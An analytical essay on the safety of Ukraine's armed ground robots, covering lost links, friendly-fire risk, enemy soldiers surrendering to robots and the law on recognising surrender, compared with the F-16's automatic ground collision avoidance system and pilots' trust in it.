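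Other soldiers still have to approach the robot. *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026) reports that the robot at the intersection needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, so somebody handled the gun about 22 times in 45 days. Someone also has to go to the weapon to clear a jammed round, unless the robot has a remote reloading system. Whoever clears the jam is working on a loaded gun that someone else controls, perhaps from kilometres away. The person clearing it should be able to lock the gun personally and keep the key until the work is finished.

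Soldiers also advance with robots. In one attack that Makar described, a robot carrying mines blew up a Russian position before the assault began. A second explosive robot then crossed the field parallel to the infantry and attacked on command, while a third fired grenades to cover the soldiers. Makar did not say how far the soldiers were from the explosives beside them. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes another 2026 attack, in which operators used two robots with machine guns and three aerial drones to kill a five-man Russian squad, with no infantry involved. Keeping soldiers out of range is the most effective containment, but a squad that needs a robot's covering fire cannot do this.

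Ukrainian units have said little publicly about how they mark their robots as friendly, perhaps because the enemy could copy the marks. DevDroid's chief executive told Ukrainska Pravda that Russians had radioed that large armoured vehicles were attacking them, when the attacker was a single camouflaged robot. Ukrainian soldiers who did not know a robot was nearby could make the same mistake and fire on it or call for help against it. Commanders can reduce this danger by telling neighbouring units where each robot is. This is harder when headquarters sends armed robots into action without always considering their technical limits, a practice one commander complained about.

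### Lost links and stranded robots

Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, says in Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware* that a robot that loses its link either stops or goes out of control. A designer would want it to enter a safe state. Beskrestnov was speaking about ground robots in general, and he did not say what happens to the gun on an armed one.

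Units try to avoid the problem by giving robots several links. One robot described in Asia Times has 16 connection points and switches automatically to whichever works best, but after one poorly connected run its operator said that 95 out of 100 missions like it would fail. That figure was a soldier's impression of one bad night. It does not contradict the ministry's high count of successes, because that count leaves out the failures.

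Some of the interference comes from a robot's own side. Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* lists "electronic fratricide", in which friendly jammers and radios disrupt a robot's link, alongside Russian jamming. In Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook*, soldiers complained of radio controls that failed when a friendly drone flew nearby, and of safety cutoffs that tripped just from driving. A cutoff that trips on rough ground strands the robot under fire and gives soldiers a good reason to bypass it, which would leave them without it if the gun turned toward friendly troops.

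Bypassing the stop function would not be difficult, since units already modify almost every robot they receive. The 93rd Brigade fits its own control board to all its models so that operators have to learn only one set of controls. The manufacturer's tests of the stop function may no longer apply after this change, so someone in the workshop has to repeat them. Crews already inspect their robots after every mission because vibration loosens bolts and damages electronics, and they could check the stop function at the same time.

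Losing a link can also bring operators physically closer to the machine. After Russian forces lost access to the Starlink satellite service, their soldiers had to control ground robots with handheld consoles, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s ground drones lost Starlink*. Being near the robot exposes them to the drones hunting it.

Ukrainian soldiers recover some stranded robots themselves, as airborne troops do in footage described by Litnarovych in *Ukrainian Soldiers Show Evacuation of Their “Wounded” Robot Comrade From the Frontline*. Particle News' *Ukraine turns to ground robots for medevac and mine clearance*, a machine-written summary, mentions a recovery robot called Mr. Hook that towed a stranded vehicle. Sending a robot makes more sense when the stranded machine is armed, because nobody has to approach a gun whose condition is unknown.

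Commanders do not seem to base their decisions about robots on affection. When a drone set fire to Dream, a supply robot named by its brigade, the commander called it an "experienced fighter" but told DW, "It's just a machine." A stranded robot with a wounded man aboard is a different problem because, as Small Wars Journal points out, drones can attack him while he is stuck there.

### Surrendering to a robot

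The men who have surrendered to Ukrainian robots were enemies, not teammates, but their cases provide rare combat evidence of how people behave when a robot is pointing a gun at them and they have to judge whether it will shoot.

In July 2025, the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced the first capture of enemy soldiers by drones and ground robots. Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* reports that an aerial drone and a ground robot carrying three anti-tank mines blew up at the entrance to a Russian dugout. As a second robot approached, the survivors wrote on cardboard that they wanted to surrender. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First* reports that Ukrainians saw the sign through a drone's camera, and that aerial drones then led two men to Ukrainian lines.

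The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) gives a different account of a capture by the same brigade in the same region and month. In it, a ground robot fired a rocket and broadcast the message "Surrender or die", and 17 Russians came out. The two accounts may describe separate events, or one event that was exaggerated as people retold it.

In January 2026, DevDroid released footage of three Russian soldiers surrendering to one of its robots, a tracked vehicle about the size of a washing machine with a machine gun on top. SOFX's *Ukrainian Ground Robot Captures Three Russian Soldiers in Unmanned Assault* (2026) describes the men leaving a badly damaged building and approaching the robot one by one with their hands raised. One seems to be covered in blood. The men take off their equipment and lie face down.

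The men were probably under threat before they saw the robot's gun. DevDroid said that unmanned systems alone had carried out the assault, and the state of the building suggests that the men had already been under fire. After surrendering, one of them looks up nervously, apparently for a drone. If one was overhead, they could not have saved themselves by running from the robot.

It is less clear how the men learned that they would live if they complied. Euromaidan Press' *For first time in history, Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive* says that they followed all commands, but not how they received them. In other surrenders, an aerial drone has dropped a note promising food and safety. A scout told Kyiv Post that an operator can also answer a soldier's questions by making the drone's camera "nod" or "shake".

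A man in a ruined building has good reason to doubt a written promise, but his captors' interests may persuade him more. The Week's *Ukrainian robot Droid TW-7.62 capturing Russian soldiers in battle fields* (2026) reports that after the January capture, DevDroid wrote that "the exchange fund has been replenished", meaning the supply of prisoners whom Ukraine can trade for its own. Killing a man who surrenders would leave Ukraine with one fewer prisoner to trade, so a Russian who knows about the exchanges has some reason to believe the note.

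Coming out one by one could also have reassured the men. Suppose the second man thinks there is a 50% chance that the operator means to kill them all, and otherwise expects him to spare everyone. Suppose also that an operator who meant to kill them would spare the first man one time in ten, to lure out the others. Seeing the first man lie down unharmed would then lower the second man's estimate of the chance of a trap from 50% to 9%, but the first man has no such evidence when he comes out.

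The robot could not search the men or tie their hands. They lay face down without their equipment, so they would have needed several seconds to attack it or run, and its gun could have fired before then. The gun had no milder response than shooting, so controlling the men depended on their belief that it would fire if they moved and would not if they stayed still. If the operator had lost the link to the robot, either the threat would have been empty or software would have had to enforce it. Soldiers eventually had to take custody of the men. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian drone units forced over 100 Russian soldiers to surrender this winter* reports that in several cases, drone operators kept prisoners in view and directed them until troops could take custody of them.

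The operator most likely made the important decisions, which were to accept the surrender, to hold fire while three men walked up to the robot, and to judge whether a man reaching for his vest was about to take it off or pull out a grenade. Euromaidan Press calls the robot autonomous, but the same article says it operates under remote supervision, and DevDroid said the mission was "completed remotely". The robot's software can find and track a person, but viewers cannot tell from the film who controlled the trigger. The film also comes from a company that sells robots.

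In a case from March 2026, the robot did much less. Russians near Huliaipole heard a machine gun and surrendered without knowing that a robot was firing it, according to a Ukrainian trainer in Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (2026). Soldiers following the robot then took the men prisoner at gunpoint, so the Russians did not have to judge what a machine would do.

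Ukraine's defence minister said that more than 100 Russians surrendered to unmanned systems during the winter, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*. There is no count of men who tried to surrender but died because an operator did not notice or believe them, so nobody can calculate how safe it is to surrender to a robot.

### A surrender that the machine does not recognise

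The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, forbids attacks on anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. The legal concern is that a machine choosing its own targets may not recognise a surrender. A turret that scans for movement and heat would detect both in a man walking out with his hands up. The problem is worse with the grenade launcher that sweeps a wood by itself, because there may be no camera to show that a man among the trees is surrendering.

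Software could learn to recognise raised hands, but soldiers also surrendered in other ways. In July the signal was handwriting on cardboard. A man with a wounded arm may be unable to raise it, and one taking off his equipment has to lower his hands. The enemy could also exploit a rule based on raised hands by walking up to the robot with hands raised and disabling it.

The risk of a false surrender is easier to accept with a robot than with a squad. Soldiers who hesitate may die, whereas an operator 10 kilometres away loses only a machine. TechRadar puts the price of a ground robot with a heavy machine gun at about $50,000. The operator can wait longer for a clear sign, which is a serious argument that remotely operated robots could make surrender safer. But he also sees less. Modern War Institute notes that slow satellite links often give operators poor video, and a man's hands may be only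 a few pixels wide. If the picture freezes, the operator should hold fire, and a robot that has lost its link should not decide by itself whether someone is surrendering.

### Automatic recovery in the F-16

In a fighter aircraft, the pilot can be the dangerous member of the team. A pilot can pass out when a hard turn drains blood from the brain, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate on a target for too long, and so fly a working aircraft into the ground. DefenceTalk quotes an engineer who counted 34 such accidents in US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of all F-16 pilot deaths to these accidents.

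F-16s used to have a system that only warned the pilot to pull up. A former F-16 pilot writes in Fighter Sweep that the warning usually came late or at very low altitude, and that the system also gave false alarms. It could not help an unconscious pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, flies the aircraft out of danger itself. It is a form of runtime assurance in which the pilot takes the place of the complex software.

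According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, Auto GCAS finds the aircraft's position by satellite and looks up the surrounding terrain in a digital map. It repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately rolled upright and pulled up hard. The pilot keeps control until that path is about to touch a safety margin above the ground. The system then takes over, performs the maneuver and returns control to the pilot.

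In an invented example, a jet dives towards flat ground at 30 degrees and 250 metres a second, losing 125 metres of height every second. If it needs one second to roll upright and then pulls up at five times the force of gravity, it loses roughly 340 metres before it levels out. The system can therefore wait to take over from the pilot until the jet is a little above 340 metres, less than three seconds from impact. At 45 degrees, it would have to act at about 640 metres.

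The system waits this long because its design priorities are, in order, to do no harm, to stay out of the pilot's way and to prevent a collision. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* explicitly ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. Fighter pilots routinely dive at the ground, and a needless climb could spoil an attack, expose the aircraft to missiles or put it in the path of another jet. A pilot who expected such climbs would switch the system off.

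Suppose that one dive in 100,000 would end in a crash, and that in 1% of the others the pilot deliberately comes within five seconds of the last safe moment to recover. A system that acted five seconds early would interrupt about 1,000 good dives for every life it saved. If a healthy pilot reaches the last safe moment only once in 100,000 dives, a system that waited until then would interrupt about one good dive for every life saved. Waiting makes it much more likely that the pilot needs help when the system acts, and the system still saves the same number of lives, provided that its map and calculation are right.

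A soldier watching a turret rarely knows when the gun will fire, because no equation predicts it and it is harder to predict than when an aircraft will hit the ground.

### Saved pilots and pilots' trust

Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop the system, announced in May 2020 that it had saved ten pilots and nine F-16s. Defence Blog quotes that count and reports that more than 600 F-16s carried the system at the time. The company has an interest in a high number, but the individual cases are unusually convincing. Popular Science describes two pilots who passed out over Nevada about six months apart. The system took control each time, and since an unconscious pilot cannot pull up, there is little doubt that both aircraft would otherwise have crashed. When a squad locks a robot's gun, nobody can be as sure that the robot was about to shoot.

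The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in late 2014. If 600 aircraft had carried it throughout the next five and a half years, it would have saved one aircraft for every 370 aircraft-years of service. Most pilots will therefore never experience a rescue. If the system also made a needless climb every few months, these pilots would experience only its mistakes, and in the Beta model of trust their opinion of it could only fall. Keeping needless climbs close to zero spares them bad experiences of the system, but they still have no good ones.

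A pilot who has never felt the aircraft take over has to get his good opinion of Auto GCAS from other people. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* reports on a visit by a foreign trainee who had blacked out in an F-16 and survived because of the system. Meeting a survivor gives such a pilot strong evidence for the system, much as one soldier's story about a swinging turret can be strong evidence against a robot.

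Researchers first studied trust in the system among its test pilots. Ho, Skoog and colleagues examined how culture, organisation and the system's capability affected these pilots' trust and reliance, and Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) analysed how the system's development history had shaped that trust. Related Air Force research found that test pilots' trust depended partly on the algorithm avoiding nuisance activations and on the design of the escape manoeuvre. These findings support the designers' priorities, but the test pilots had helped develop the system and understood it far better than an ordinary pilot could. Some of the researchers also worked for the organisations that built it.

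A later study surveyed 142 operational Air Force pilots. Their trust in the system was related to their own characteristics, what they had learned about the system and the situation. In what appears to be the same survey, pilots who found the system useful were much more likely to use it, while ease of use was only moderately related to how useful they found it. These correlations cannot establish that finding the system useful led pilots to use it, since pilots who already relied on it may have called it useful for that reason.

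A pilot can override an automatic recovery, which protects him if the map is wrong and presumably makes it easier to accept a machine that can take the controls. The override's effect on trust is hard to measure, because researchers would have to compare pilots who have it with pilots who do not, and few air forces would remove it for an experiment. The override also weakens the protection in one of the cases that matter most, because a disoriented pilot, unlike an unconscious one, may feel sure that he is flying level and cancel a recovery that could save him.

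*Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* (Host) reports that the system in this newer fighter first prompts the pilot and takes over only if he does not respond, so a conscious pilot can correct his own mistake. In either aircraft, the pilot loses authority for only seconds, so he gives up much less than a commander who lets a robot choose its own targets.

### How far the comparison goes

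Danger helped persuade both soldiers and pilots to accept these systems. DevDroid's chief executive told Ukrainska Pravda that soldiers used to joke about ground robots because pickup trucks kept overtaking them. Then a Russian drone unit arrived, three or four pickups burned, and the robots kept going. He sells robots, but his account is plausible, and it describes a sensible choice that requires little trust. A soldier who thinks a robot is unreliable may still prefer losing it to driving the truck himself, but that preference gives him no reason to trust an armed robot enough to walk in front of its gun.

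Pilots had more to accept, because the recovery system overrules them while they are on board, but its designers had time to earn that acceptance. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, research took nearly three decades, with flight tests on the F-16 from 2009. In Ukraine, the number of units with ground robots rose from 117 to 230 in about six months of 2026, and soldiers told Euromaidan Press that good practice goes out of date in about the same time. Only five of 13 manufacturers passed a live-fire test that the 3rd Assault Brigade and a Ukrainian research institute ran. An infantryman who receives an unfamiliar robot has much less evidence to judge it by than an F-16 pilot has for the recovery system.

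Auto GCAS also has an easier task than a robot that decides when to shoot. It avoids terrain, which is stationary, whereas an enemy can move, jam radios and pose as friendly. A mistaken climb, unlike a mistaken burst of fire, is also usually harmless. The success of Auto GCAS is therefore weak evidence that a robot could safely decide when to shoot, but better evidence for a machine that briefly stops a person from shooting.

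A lock that keeps a robot's gun from firing towards a friendly soldier's radio beacon could work on the same principle. It would not interfere with the turret or the operator until he pulled the trigger, and it would release the gun as soon as the barrel no longer pointed towards the beacon. A needless block might last only a fraction of a second, so operators would have less reason to disable this lock than one that shut the gun down whenever the turret made a suspicious turn. But the lock would need the current positions of running soldiers, whereas the F-16 uses a map of the ground that stays correct for years.
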